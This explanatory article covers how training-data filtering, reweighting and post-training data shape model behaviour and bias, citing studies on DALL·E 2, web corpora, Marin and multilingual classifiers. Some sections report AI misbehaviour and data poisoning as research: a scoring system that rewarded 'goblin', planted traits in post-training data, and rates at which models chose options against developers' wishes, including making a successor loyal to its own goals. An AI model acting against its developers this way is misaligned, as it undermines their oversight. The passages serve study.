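The best-documented case is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI program that generates pictures from written descriptions. In 2022, OpenAI described how it had prepared the program's training data, which consisted of hundreds of millions of captioned images. It wanted to remove the violent and sexual ones.

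OpenAI staff defined each category, collected a few hundred images inside and outside it, and trained classifiers, which they improved by labelling images that were difficult to classify. They set the thresholds to favour recall over precision, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model something new later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images broke none of OpenAI's rules.

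To check the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered dataset. The filtered model generated less explicit content, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more men than women, while the filtered model generated almost only men.

OpenAI suggested two causes. Women may have appeared in sexualised images more often than men, even if the dataset contained equal numbers of both. The classifiers may also have been biased, despite efforts to prevent it. The team used the captions to measure the effect across the whole dataset in a few minutes, and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

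By the odds formula, those reductions would lower women's share from 50% to 47.8%, which seems far too little to make nearly every chief executive a man. The filters may have removed pictures of women in business settings at a higher rate than pictures of women in general, or the model may have exaggerated the skew in its data. OpenAI did not report removal rates for pictures of executives or how many pictures it generated, so the caption counts support the direction of the change but do not explain its size.

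### Reweighting the images that remained

OpenAI corrected the skew by making some images count more in training. In its example, a dataset starts with equal numbers of cat and dog photos, and a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats, leaving one dog for every two cats. Counting the model's error on each dog photo twice makes the model learn as though it had seen equal numbers.

The method does not require anyone to list the categories that need correcting. OpenAI drew equal numbers of images from the filtered and unfiltered datasets and trained a classifier to predict which dataset each image came from. Each image in the filtered dataset then received the weight

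weight = P(unfiltered) / P(filtered)

where P(unfiltered) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the image came from the unfiltered dataset, and P(filtered) is 1 minus that. If P(unfiltered) is 0.8, the weight is 4. The table applies the formula to the cats and dogs.

| | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Share before filtering | 50% | 50% |
| Share after filtering | 67% | 33% |
| P(unfiltered) | 0.43 | 0.60 |
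| Weight | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Share after weighting | 50% | 50% |

The classifier has to be fairly weak for this to work. A powerful one could learn the filter's exact rule and would then give every remaining photo the same weight, because they all passed the filter. In the example, 37.5% of the photos remain, so each is 0.375 times as common in the unfiltered dataset as in the filtered one, whether it shows a cat or a dog. Every weight would be 0.375, and the correction would do nothing. A weaker classifier can detect only that a photo shows a dog, so it gives the photo the average correction for dogs. OpenAI used a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the output of a small existing image model.

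OpenAI then trained its filtered model further with these weights. On the prompts where the team had found a bias, the model now behaved much more like the unfiltered model. In weighted counts of the captions, "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their original frequencies. The classifier had used only the images, so the captions were a fairly independent check.

This method restores the mix of the unfiltered dataset, including that dataset's faults. The unfiltered model already drew more male than female executives, and OpenAI did not try to change that here. Weighting also cannot restore a kind of image that the filter removed entirely. If the filter had removed every black dog, counting the other dogs twice would not teach the model what a black dog looks like.

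OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that, for the next version, the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery. This gave it more training data and, according to the card, reduced the model's bias against generating women.

The card also reports that when a prompt did not specify people's appearance, DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who appeared white, female and young. OpenAI responded by having ChatGPT add more varied descriptions to users' prompts. The card does not compare models that differed only in their filters, so it does not show how much the looser filters contributed to either result.

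### Tracing a model's text back to its corpus

For text, the evidence is strongest on style and vocabulary. Mansour and Heckel's small classifier told similar web corpora apart far better than two researchers could. They also tested whether the differences between corpora carry over into what a model writes.

The test used three existing models, each trained on a single corpus: Falcon-7B on RefinedWeb, DCLM-7B on DCLM, and a 1.8-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu. Each model generated 8,192 texts, starting each one from a single token. A classifier trained only on the original corpora then predicted which corpus each text came closest to. A repeat of the test used versions of Falcon and DCLM that had been through instruction tuning, the later training in which a model learns to answer requests.

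| Text to classify | Three corpora (guessing: 33%) | RefinedWeb or DCLM (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original web text | 89.76% | 99.0% |
| Written by the models | 89.15% | 97.4% |
| Written after instruction tuning | not tested | 89.1% |

The classifier was almost as accurate on the models' writing as on the original web pages. Its training data included no text written by these models, so it could not have succeeded by learning each model's quirks. Instruction tuning made the source harder, but not impossible, to identify.

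In a related test, Mansour and Heckel found that the estimated proportions of most sources in two models' output were close to those in their training data. The models had been trained on known mixtures of sources such as books, computer code and Wikipedia, and a classifier sorted 2,048 random texts from each model by source. One model had never trained on scientific papers from arXiv or on Stack Exchange, and the classifier assigned almost none of its texts to either. The classifier mainly confused C4 with other Common Crawl text, because the two overlap.

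Some of the differences that make a corpus recognisable are trivial. The program that extracted DCLM's text often put blank lines between sentences, which makes its documents easy to spot. To find out how much formatting matters, Mansour and Heckel changed text from C4 and FineWeb in several ways and trained a new classifier for each change. Accuracy fell from about 87% to 72% when they removed line breaks, lists and similar formatting. A simpler classifier that used only word counts reached 63%. When a language model rewrote the texts with as little formatting as possible, accuracy was 66%. Formatting therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the difference.

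Mansour and Heckel called these traces "bias" in an early version of their paper, following research on images. They switched to "fingerprint" because readers might think they meant social bias, such as prejudice about gender or race. Their results show that a model reproduces recognisable patterns from its corpus, and these patterns may be unrelated to social bias.

The same paper includes a nearly direct test of a quality filter. Mansour and Heckel trained one 160-million-parameter model on 3.2 billion tokens of FineWeb and another on the same amount of FineWeb-Edu, its educational subset. The table gives each model's perplexity, where lower is better.

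| Text to predict | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 28.9 | 23.7 |
| WikiText-103, from good Wikipedia articles | 44.6 | 45.4 |
| FineWeb | 34.4 | 45.1 |
| Paloma, a wide range of sources including Twitter and Reddit | 54.3 | 66.3 |

The filter made the model better at predicting educational pages and worse at predicting ordinary web pages, presumably including the beekeeper's chatty post. These models are tiny and were trained on little text, so the gap could be smaller in a large model trained on far more pages of every kind.

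### Goblins and other verbal habits

Developers usually train a model further after it has learned from the main corpus, and a slight preference at that stage can also become a habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such case. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. Neither word was common enough to seem alarming, but the habit grew in later models.

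A "Nerdy" personality that users could select produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output. OpenAI had trained this personality with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a score for each one. The scoring system was meant to reward playfulness, but in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, it also scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

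During training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy personality as in answers with it. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own answers as training examples reinforced the habit, and it found many creature words in the examples for GPT-5.5. Although the cause was a scoring system rather than a corpus filter, the case shows how a preference nobody intended can spread when programs judge text at scale.

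Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire reproduced this kind of effect on purpose. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), they rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in a set of instruction examples to show a chosen trait, such as formality, overconfidence or a fondness for goblins. For another 5% of prompts, in a set that teaches a model which of two answers is better, they made the preferred answer show the trait and the rejected one neutral. These changes were enough to teach each trait to an 8-billion-parameter model. Goodfire's post about the research, *Predictive Data Debugging*, reports that the model trained on the goblin examples mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, even on unrelated subjects.

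An increase from 5% of the training prompts to half of the answers is much larger than simple copying would produce. Pairs of answers probably have such a strong effect because each pair directly teaches the model that the trait is better. A corpus filter only changes how often the model sees different kinds of text, so these experiments do not show that a corpus skew would grow in the same way.

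Goodfire also found that an existing set of about 260,000 answer pairs, released by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), taught models unintended behaviours. Training on it made models more likely to supply links on sensitive subjects, and most of the links were invented. Goodfire's method predicted before training which behaviours would become more or less common, and the predictions explained about 90% of the variation in what the model learned. Ai2 notes that outsiders could do this work because it publishes each stage of its models. Goodfire could change one stage and compare the result with the official version.

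### How quality and toxicity filters change a model

A filter can also change a trait it was not designed to measure. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two corpora. One filter was a quality classifier that Google had used for its models and that took Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites as its reference set. Another was Perspective, a program that scores text for insults, threats and profanity. They also tried inverse filters, which removed the text with the best scores.

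The table shows how some filters on C4 affected the models' average performance on question-answering tests, compared with a model trained on the whole corpus.

| Filter | Text kept | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, mildest threshold | 91% | +2.5% |
| Quality, strictest threshold | 46% | +0.7% |
| Inverse quality | 73% | −3.1% |
| Toxicity, mildest threshold | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity, strictest threshold | 61% | −2.7% |
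| Inverse toxicity | 92% | +1.7% |

Removing toxic text from the training data made models less likely to write toxic text but worse at recognising it, which matters for a model that moderates comments. Models recognised toxic text best when the training data left out the text that was least toxic. Quality filtering improved performance on most tests but also made models more likely to write toxic text.

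Books may be part of the reason. They scored high for quality but also contained more profanity and sexual content than other sources, so a filter that selects for book-like writing could increase the share of profane and sexual passages. Leaving books out of the other corpus reduced toxic output. This explanation is incomplete, because models trained with the inverse quality filter also wrote more toxic text.

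The effects of quality filtering on knowledge were just as hard to predict from the documents it removed. The classifier gave academic and biomedical text low scores, yet filtering helped most on academic and biomedical questions. It hurt performance on questions about books, although books scored high.

The study used Perspective both to filter the training text and to score the models' output, so any blind spot in Perspective would affect both. The differences of a percentage point or two may partly reflect chance. The models are also small and old by current standards, and the study tested them for toxic writing without the later training that teaches a model to avoid it.

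### Removing one subject from the corpus

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a larger test of this kind and followed the models through later training. To test whether training on text about badly behaved AI systems makes a model more likely to behave badly, they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents about AI. They used a list of terms to flag these documents, which made up 9.3% of the main corpus and included science fiction about evil computers. For the runs without them, they repeated other documents to keep the total the same. Each run took about 20,000 chip-hours, or $60,000 at $3 an hour.

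The researchers then gave the models situations in which an AI assistant could act as its developers wanted or against their wishes. In one, an assistant designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. On questions based on articles about AI safety, the unfiltered model chose the option that went against the developers' wishes 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On questions based on textbooks, the figures were 40% and 22%.

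Adding text had a larger effect than removing it. When synthetic stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems made up about 1% of the training text, the model chose the bad option only 9% of the time on the article questions. Also filtering out the web's existing discussion of AI made little further difference.

Later training reduced these effects but did not remove them. The model with the added positive examples and the unfiltered model received the same training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. When prompted to behave well, the first chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Later training can also reverse the effect of a skew in the corpus. A model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AI did worse than the unfiltered model before later training but better after it.

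This is good evidence that a corpus filter can change a model's choices as well as its style. However, the filter removed nearly everything on one subject, whereas many filters favour one group over another by only a few percentage points. The researchers also trained only one model for each condition, so their error estimates cover differences in prompt wording but not random variation between training runs.

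### Stereotypes and the effect of later training

There is much less evidence on whether filters change how large text models treat social groups, especially after later training. In one of the closest tests, Yahia and colleagues used the one-billion-parameter *DataDecide* models, which share the same settings but were trained on 25 different corpora. They tested the models on pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as one calling the people of a country lazy and another calling them diligent. A model with no overall preference would favour the stereotype 50% of the time.

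One filter kept only the 10% of documents that a copy of the DCLM classifier ranked highest. It raised the stereotype score by 3.70 percentage points on one set of sentence pairs and 2.00 on another when applied to a mixture of RefinedWeb and other web text. When applied to DCLM itself, it lowered the score by 1.85 points on the first set and raised it by 1.00 on the second.

Most of these changes could be due to chance. Among the ten smaller models that differed only in their seeds, scores on the first set had a standard deviation of 1.21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 for the difference between two runs. If the larger models vary as much, the rise of 3.70 points is a little over two standard deviations and the fall of 1.85 is about one. With so many corpora and kinds of bias to compare, a few differences of that size would appear even if the filters had no effect.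 Chance matters even more for particular kinds of bias, and scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44 points between seeds.

But models do seem to learn stereotypes from the corpus. Yahia and colleagues counted how often the words in each sentence pair appeared together in the training text. Models tended to prefer a stereotype more strongly when its words appeared together more often. In one model, this preference formed in about the first 7% of training, and later stages changed it only slightly. Filters may have such small and inconsistent effects because the same stereotypes are common in most web text, so many remain after filtering.

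Later training can still change how a model portrays people. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026), researchers gave successive versions of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model prompts to write about workers in 15 occupations. The prompts didn't state the workers' gender. Each of three later training stages made the model more likely to write about a woman. After the last stage, the odds were 3.14 times those of the base model, the version before any later training. For an occupation in which the base model wrote about a woman half the time, the final version would do so about 76% of the time.

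The training text does not obviously explain this shift. Words for women were only 7.7% more common than words for men in the 2.1 million examples used at the first of these stages, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. The later stages raised the number of women across occupations but left the base model's stereotypes about which jobs women do in place, so measuring only the overall share of women would have missed them.

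None of these experiments compared how models trained on filtered and unfiltered text write about social groups after further training. That comparison would show whether the large differences in removal rates between dialects, regions and identities still matter in a finished model.

Checking individual examples cannot show whether the skew reaches the model either. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, found that machine-written examples that each looked harmless could together bias small models against a particular group. They built the data deliberately and used it only for later training, so the result does not show that ordinary filtering has this effect.

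## Correcting or avoiding the skew

Once an audit has shown that a filter favours some kinds of text, a team can keep more of the affected text by setting a separate threshold for each kind, by keeping everything and controlling how often the model trains on each kind, or by filtering less. OpenAI instead reweighted DALL·E 2's training data after filtering, which corrected the mix but could not bring back the images that the filter had removed.

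### Separate thresholds for each topic

Suppose a crawl has 100 million documents and a team wants to keep 10 million. A single global threshold keeps the 10 million with the highest scores, whatever their topic. A top-10% rule ranks documents within each topic and keeps the highest-scoring tenth of each. The table shows a hypothetical crawl in which the global threshold keeps 30% of science pages, 8% of news pages and 2% of hobby pages.

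| Topic | Crawl | One global threshold | Top 10% of each topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 20 million (20%) | 6 million (60%) | 2 million (20%) |
| News | 40 million (40%) | 3.2 million (32%) | 4 million (40%) |
| Hobbies | 40 million (40%) | 0.8 million (8%) | 4 million (40%) |

The two corpora are the same size but have only 6 million documents in common. The top-10% rule drops 4 million science pages that pass the global threshold and replaces them with 3.2 million hobby pages and 800,000 news pages that fail it. To be kept, the beekeeper's post would have to rank in the top 2% of hobby pages under the global threshold, but only in the top 10% under the other rule.

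The top-10% rule makes the corpus worse if a score means the same thing in every topic, so that a science page that scores 0.8 really is more useful than a hobby page that scores 0.6. If the classifier just prefers the way scientists write, the rule removes a bias without making the corpus less useful.

Much of a quality filter's benefit can come from changing the mix of topics. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorted web pages by topic and format and found that FineWeb-Edu's classifier changes the proportions of both. Copying those proportions without using the classifier to pick individual pages kept up to 84% of the filter's gain on benchmarks. A team that keeps every topic at its original share might therefore lose much of the benchmark gain. Average accuracy was 51.6% with no quality filter, 54.2% with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, and 56.2% with the classifier plus an optimised mix of topics and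 formats. The DCLM classifier's proportions did considerably worse on their own, which suggests that this classifier selects for something other than topic and format.

A rule that keeps a tenth of every topic does so even when a topic is almost entirely spam. It also leaves any bias within a topic uncorrected. If hobby pages in dialect score 0.2 standard deviations lower than other hobby pages, a threshold that keeps 10% of the others keeps only 6.9% of the dialect pages. Setting separate thresholds for dialect would require a reliable dialect label on every page, and the labels available for African American Language are often wrong.

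### Separate thresholds for each language

Scores and statistics are even harder to compare across languages. A limit on average word length that suits English, for example, could remove ordinary text in a language with long compound words. For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues compared five ways of adapting the thresholds in their English rules to other languages.

| Method | Threshold in the new language |
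|---|---|
| English | The same value as in English |
| MeanStd | As many standard deviations from the language's own average as the English threshold is from the English average |
| Quantile | The value that removes the same share of text as the rule removes in English |
| 10Tail | The value that removes exactly 10% of a reference text |
| MedianRatio | The English threshold, scaled by the ratio between the two languages' medians |

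They trained a model on the results for each of nine test languages, leaving out combinations that removed more than 75% of the data or none of it. Each method relies on an assumption about the new language. Quantile, for instance, relies on the new language's data having as much junk as the English data, which is false for the Lombard corpora in which about nine lines in ten were unusable.

When a quality classifier scores pages in a language it wasn't trained on, selecting pages by rank can work even if the scores are too low for a fixed threshold. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and ran it on French. Only a tenth of the French pages scored above 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a threshold of 0.5 would have removed more than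 90% of them. But a model trained on pages selected by rank averaged 41.5% on French benchmarks, compared with 40.9% for one trained on pages chosen by a classifier trained on French.

The best share of text to keep also varies. Turki and colleagues compared different shares using models with a billion parameters. When they kept 15% of French text instead of 10%, using a classifier trained on many languages, average accuracy rose from 40.6% to 42.1%. The largest gain, from 42.2% to 47.3%, was on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge, so the stricter threshold may have removed useful text about local subjects. In Arabic, average accuracy was 37.6% when they kept 56% of the text and about 37% when they kept 10% or 20%, although they had to repeat the smaller selections to fill the training run. Changing only the random seed for the classifier's training sample moved the French average by 0.8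 points and the Arabic average by 0.3, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* extends two English classifiers, FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's, to more than 100 languages. A language model translated about 5 million web documents into English, and the English classifiers scored the translations. A small network then learned to predict those scores from the original text. In languages missing from its training data, the network still scored encyclopedia-style text above ordinary web pages, but it tended to score all text lower. A single threshold across all languages would have penalised those languages, so the researchers kept the top 10% of each.

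One test for cultural bias used CulturalBench, a set of questions about life in different countries. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on text selected by the FineWeb-Edu version scored 61.6%, and one trained on text selected by a classifier built from examples in many languages scored 61.4%. When the classifier's network had learned only from English text, the score fell to 59.3%. Extending the classifier to other languages therefore seems to have added little bias, provided it learned from those languages. But the comparison can't rule out a bias that both classifiers share, and keeping the top 10% of text in each language doesn't change the standard used to judge which text is good.

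### Sorting and reweighting instead of discarding

A team can also sort the documents into groups and choose how often to sample from each, so that low-scoring text becomes rarer instead of disappearing. Held describes how Marin, an open project to train language models, did this in 2026.

Marin's pipeline started with 18.71 billion documents containing 25.25 trillion tokens. It removed 2.33 billion duplicates, which held 2.13 trillion tokens. It then dropped every document that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark, which removed another 13.66 billion tokens. A program assigned each remaining document to one of 40 topics, and a quality classifier placed it in one of five bands, producing 200 groups. The team set the band boundaries separately for types of content such as code, prose and mathematics, so that the type the classifier scores highest doesn't fill the top band.

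To decide how often to sample each group, the Marin team trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures and measured their benchmark scores. It then fitted a regression to predict the score from the 200 sampling weights and used the predictions to choose the weights for the large model. Ai2 studied this kind of experiment and found that the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of groups, and that very small models give noisy results. Marin had about five runs for each group, so finer groups, such as dialects within topics, would have required many more runs.

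Held argues that relatively low-quality documents are still useful because much of what a model encounters in the world is messy. Reweighting is also easier to reverse than deletion. If auditors later find too little hobby writing, the team can give it more weight without going back to the crawl.

Sampling the bottom quality band less often, instead of deleting it, reduces the skew from a biased classifier but doesn't remove it. Suppose the classifier puts 60% of dialect hobby pages in the bottom band, compared with 30% of other hobby pages, and the team samples that band at a quarter of the normal rate. Dialect pages then keep 55% of their original weight (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25) and the others keep 77.5%, so the odds of drawing a dialect page rather than another hobby page fall by 29%. Deleting the band would have cut those odds by 43%.

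### How the choice of benchmarks matters

Marin's method also moves part of the bias into the choice of benchmarks. If adding more hobby writing does not raise any benchmark score, the regression will give that writing a low weight, even if it is useful in other ways.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tested openly selecting training data to match benchmarks. The researchers ranked a sample of 10 million web documents by similarity to benchmark questions, then trained a fastText classifier to predict which documents would rank in the top 10%. A model trained on the documents selected this way needed less than half as much computation to reach the same score as one trained on DCLM's corpus. But models trained on data selected to match ten standard benchmarks did best on those ten at the expense of broader abilities. Models trained on data selected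 to match 39 other benchmarks remained competitive on the original ten.

The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) from Poolside, a company that makes coding models, gives a smaller example. A data mixture tuned on coding benchmarks improved results on those benchmarks and other coding tests, but slightly worsened results on common-sense tests.

Wider sets of benchmarks reduce this problem. The mixtures in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) had the highest average accuracy among the methods compared, even on benchmarks not used to choose them. However, these held-out tests were also benchmarks and could have the same gaps. A team could protect dialect or hobby writing by adding the model's loss on a sample of it to the scores that the regression predicts. It could also set a minimum weight for each group.

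### Repeating scarce text

Raising a small group's weight means showing the model the same documents more often. To raise a dialect from 0.1% of a corpus to 1%, a team would have to repeat each document in that dialect about ten times.

In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues examined this problem in more than 2,000 training runs that mixed scarce text with plentiful general text. The model did not learn enough from the scarce text when the mixture contained too little of it, but using too much meant repeating the same documents for smaller and smaller gains. Eventually the model overfitted, learning those particular documents at the expense of its performance on new text.

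Repeating a good selection of text can work better than training once on a larger random sample. *Repetition over Diversity* trained models with 350 million parameters on 100 billion tokens of German. One selection had 28 billion tokens, so training went through it about 3.6 times. The resulting model averaged 39.2% on benchmarks, compared with 34.4% for a model trained once on 100 billion tokens of random web text. But another team's selection, repeated 4.8 times, did worse than the random text, at 33.1%. Repetition helps only if the selected text is good enough, and it also repeats any bias in the selection.

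Poolside reduced the repetition of small, high-quality datasets by having a model rephrase them. Rephrasing can reword the same facts, but it would be a poor way to get more dialect text if the model rewrote the dialect in standard English.

### Training without a filter

The most drastic way to avoid a filter's bias is to train without the filter. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto tested this in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. Training on all of Common Crawl would have cost too much, so they took random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from a 240-trillion-token crawl. They applied five filters to the smallest sample.

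| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two very common English words | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Documents without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Documents that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass those three rules and several similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb's documents after deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

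They trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text as needed, and measured the models' loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of machine-written texts. None of these is raw web text, so the tests did not obviously favour the unfiltered sample.

The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, seemed unlikely ever to do better on the unfiltered text than on the first four filtered sets. With enough training, models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered sets. The strictest filter had left only about 14 million tokens, which might have made the comparison unfair, so the researchers increased that set to 100 million tokens. Large enough models still did better on the unfiltered text.

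Unfiltered text needed much more training to overtake RefinedWeb's selection when the sample was larger. For a model with a billion parameters, it took about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. The researchers extrapolated to the full crawl and estimated that unfiltered text would overtake the selection at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ they cite for the largest current training runs, though they also cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. The estimate is very uncertain because the full crawl is 24,000 times the size of their largest sample.

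Large models also tolerated deliberately corrupted text. The team added web documents with their words in random order, in amounts up to eight times the size of the original sample. A 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with the shuffled documents than without them, except with the largest amount, where training was too short to tell. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains both "France" and "Paris". The researchers suggest that a large model, unlike a small one, has enough capacity to learn from bad text without disturbing what it learns from good text.

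### When a filter still helps

A filter can still help by removing false statements. In a simple model that Mohri and colleagues analyse, what matters is whether the filter keeps correct pages at a higher rate than wrong ones. If a share P of the pages relevant to a question give the right answer, and the filter keeps a share a of those and a share b of the others, then

share that are right after filtering = Pa / (Pa + (1 − P)b)

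A filter that favors polished writing can make a corpus less accurate. Suppose 90% of pages about a beekeeping question have the right answer, mostly in chatty posts, while the wrong answers are mostly on polished sales pages. If the filter keeps 2% of the right pages and 6% of the wrong ones, only 75% of the remaining pages are right.

The experiments did not test false but well-written text. The researchers expect a model to learn an error, such as that Copenhagen is the capital of France, if it reads it often enough. When they had a language model check documents related to four exam subjects, far more documents supported the right answer than contradicted it. This is reassuring about those subjects, but it is weak evidence about subjects on which the web is often wrong.

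The study mainly measured loss, along with three easy benchmarks that gave noisier results. It did not test whether the models wrote about social groups with less skew. An unfiltered crawl is also not a balanced sample of people or subjects, because it contains everything from spam to abuse in whatever proportions the crawler found. The study left out later training, and its pool dates from before 2023, when the web had less machine-written text.

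For now, the more practical question is how much to filter. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* estimates that the best share of data to keep rises from 3% at 10²⁰ training operations to 30% at 10²³. If two groups' average scores differ by 0.2 standard deviations, that change would raise the lower-scoring group's retention rate from 62% to 78% of the other group's. But the largest models in the study were trained with 10²² operations, so the 30% figure is an extrapolation. Nait Saada and colleagues ran a similar test with ordinary quality classifiers and found no clear trend once they allowed for noise.

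### Why better data can still matter

Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared the progress from better training data with that from better model designs. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a typical public corpus and a typical published recipe for building a model. They trained small models with combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

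At the largest budget, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data was worth as much as 12 times the computation, while improving the model was worth 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, since the sum of the two effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

Both results can hold because the two studies differed in how much text the models had relative to computation. A model with 300 million parameters uses up 10¹⁹ operations after about 5.6 billion tokens. Even the 2019 corpus had about 9 billion tokens, so Patel and Han's models could train on good text without running out. In the no-filter experiments, a strict filter left so little text that a model had to repeat it many times, while the unfiltered sample still contained text the model had not seen. Filtering therefore helps most when a team has more text than it has the computation to train on. As computation grows faster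 than the supply of text, the discarded pages become more useful.

Patel and Han warn that their gains might shrink for larger models, which have more capacity to absorb poor text, and they themselves cite the no-filter experiments. The 12-fold gain does not measure the effect of filtering alone, because the later corpora also came from much broader crawls and better text extraction. Their filters may also have raised scores partly by selecting text that resembles the benchmarks.

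A developer can't infer the right threshold from either study, because it depends on the size of the model, the amount of text available and the number of times the training run will repeat that text. If any of these changes, a threshold that suited the last model may be too strict for the next.

### A release routine

Any of these corrections can stop working when someone changes another part of the pipeline. For example, a new text extractor can change a classifier's scores even if the classifier itself stays the same. A team therefore needs to check each new version of the corpus before training on it.

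The routine starts with version control, which should record the exact code, classifier, reference set, thresholds and sampling weights that produced each corpus. Poolside keeps the settings for every run in one code repository and can trace a token in its training data back through filtering and deduplication to the source document. With such a record, a team that notices a skew can rerun the steps one at a time to find the cause.

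Records of outside data are harder to keep complete. Held explains that Marin notes the exact version of each dataset where it can, but downloads the data from its original publishers instead of storing public copies. This respects creators who withdraw their work, but prevents anyone from later rebuilding exactly the same corpus.

The team should also save a random sample of the documents that each step rejects, with their scores, and a matching sample of those it keeps. A hundred thousand average web pages take up only about 340 megabytes, so this is practical even for a long pipeline. Rare groups need larger samples of their own. If a creator withdraws a document, the team can delete the text and keep only the counts.

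After every change, the team reruns the audit by group and compares the results with the previous version's. A useful measure is the retention ratio, the share of a group's documents that the pipeline keeps divided by the share it keeps of other documents on the same topics. The team should calculate this for the whole pipeline as well as for each filter, because small losses at several filters can compound.

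Before seeing the results, the team decides what ratio will stop a release. It might choose 0.8, the ratio in the earlier example about job applicants, though no experiment has shown that harm to a language model begins there. The limit also affects how many documents the team must check. If the pipeline keeps 2% of comparable documents, a ratio of 0.8 means it keeps 1.6% of the group's documents. Measuring that rate to within 0.4 percentage points requires a sample of about 3,800 of the group's documents, taken before filtering.

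A team that checks 50 groups at the usual 95% confidence level should expect two or three false alarms even if nothing is wrong, so it should repeat any failed check on a fresh sample. If the failure is real, the team can fix the filter, adjust the sampling weights or release the corpus with a written reason for accepting the difference. Setting the limit in advance matters because the team may have spent months on the corpus by the time the results arrive and will be tempted to call any difference acceptable.
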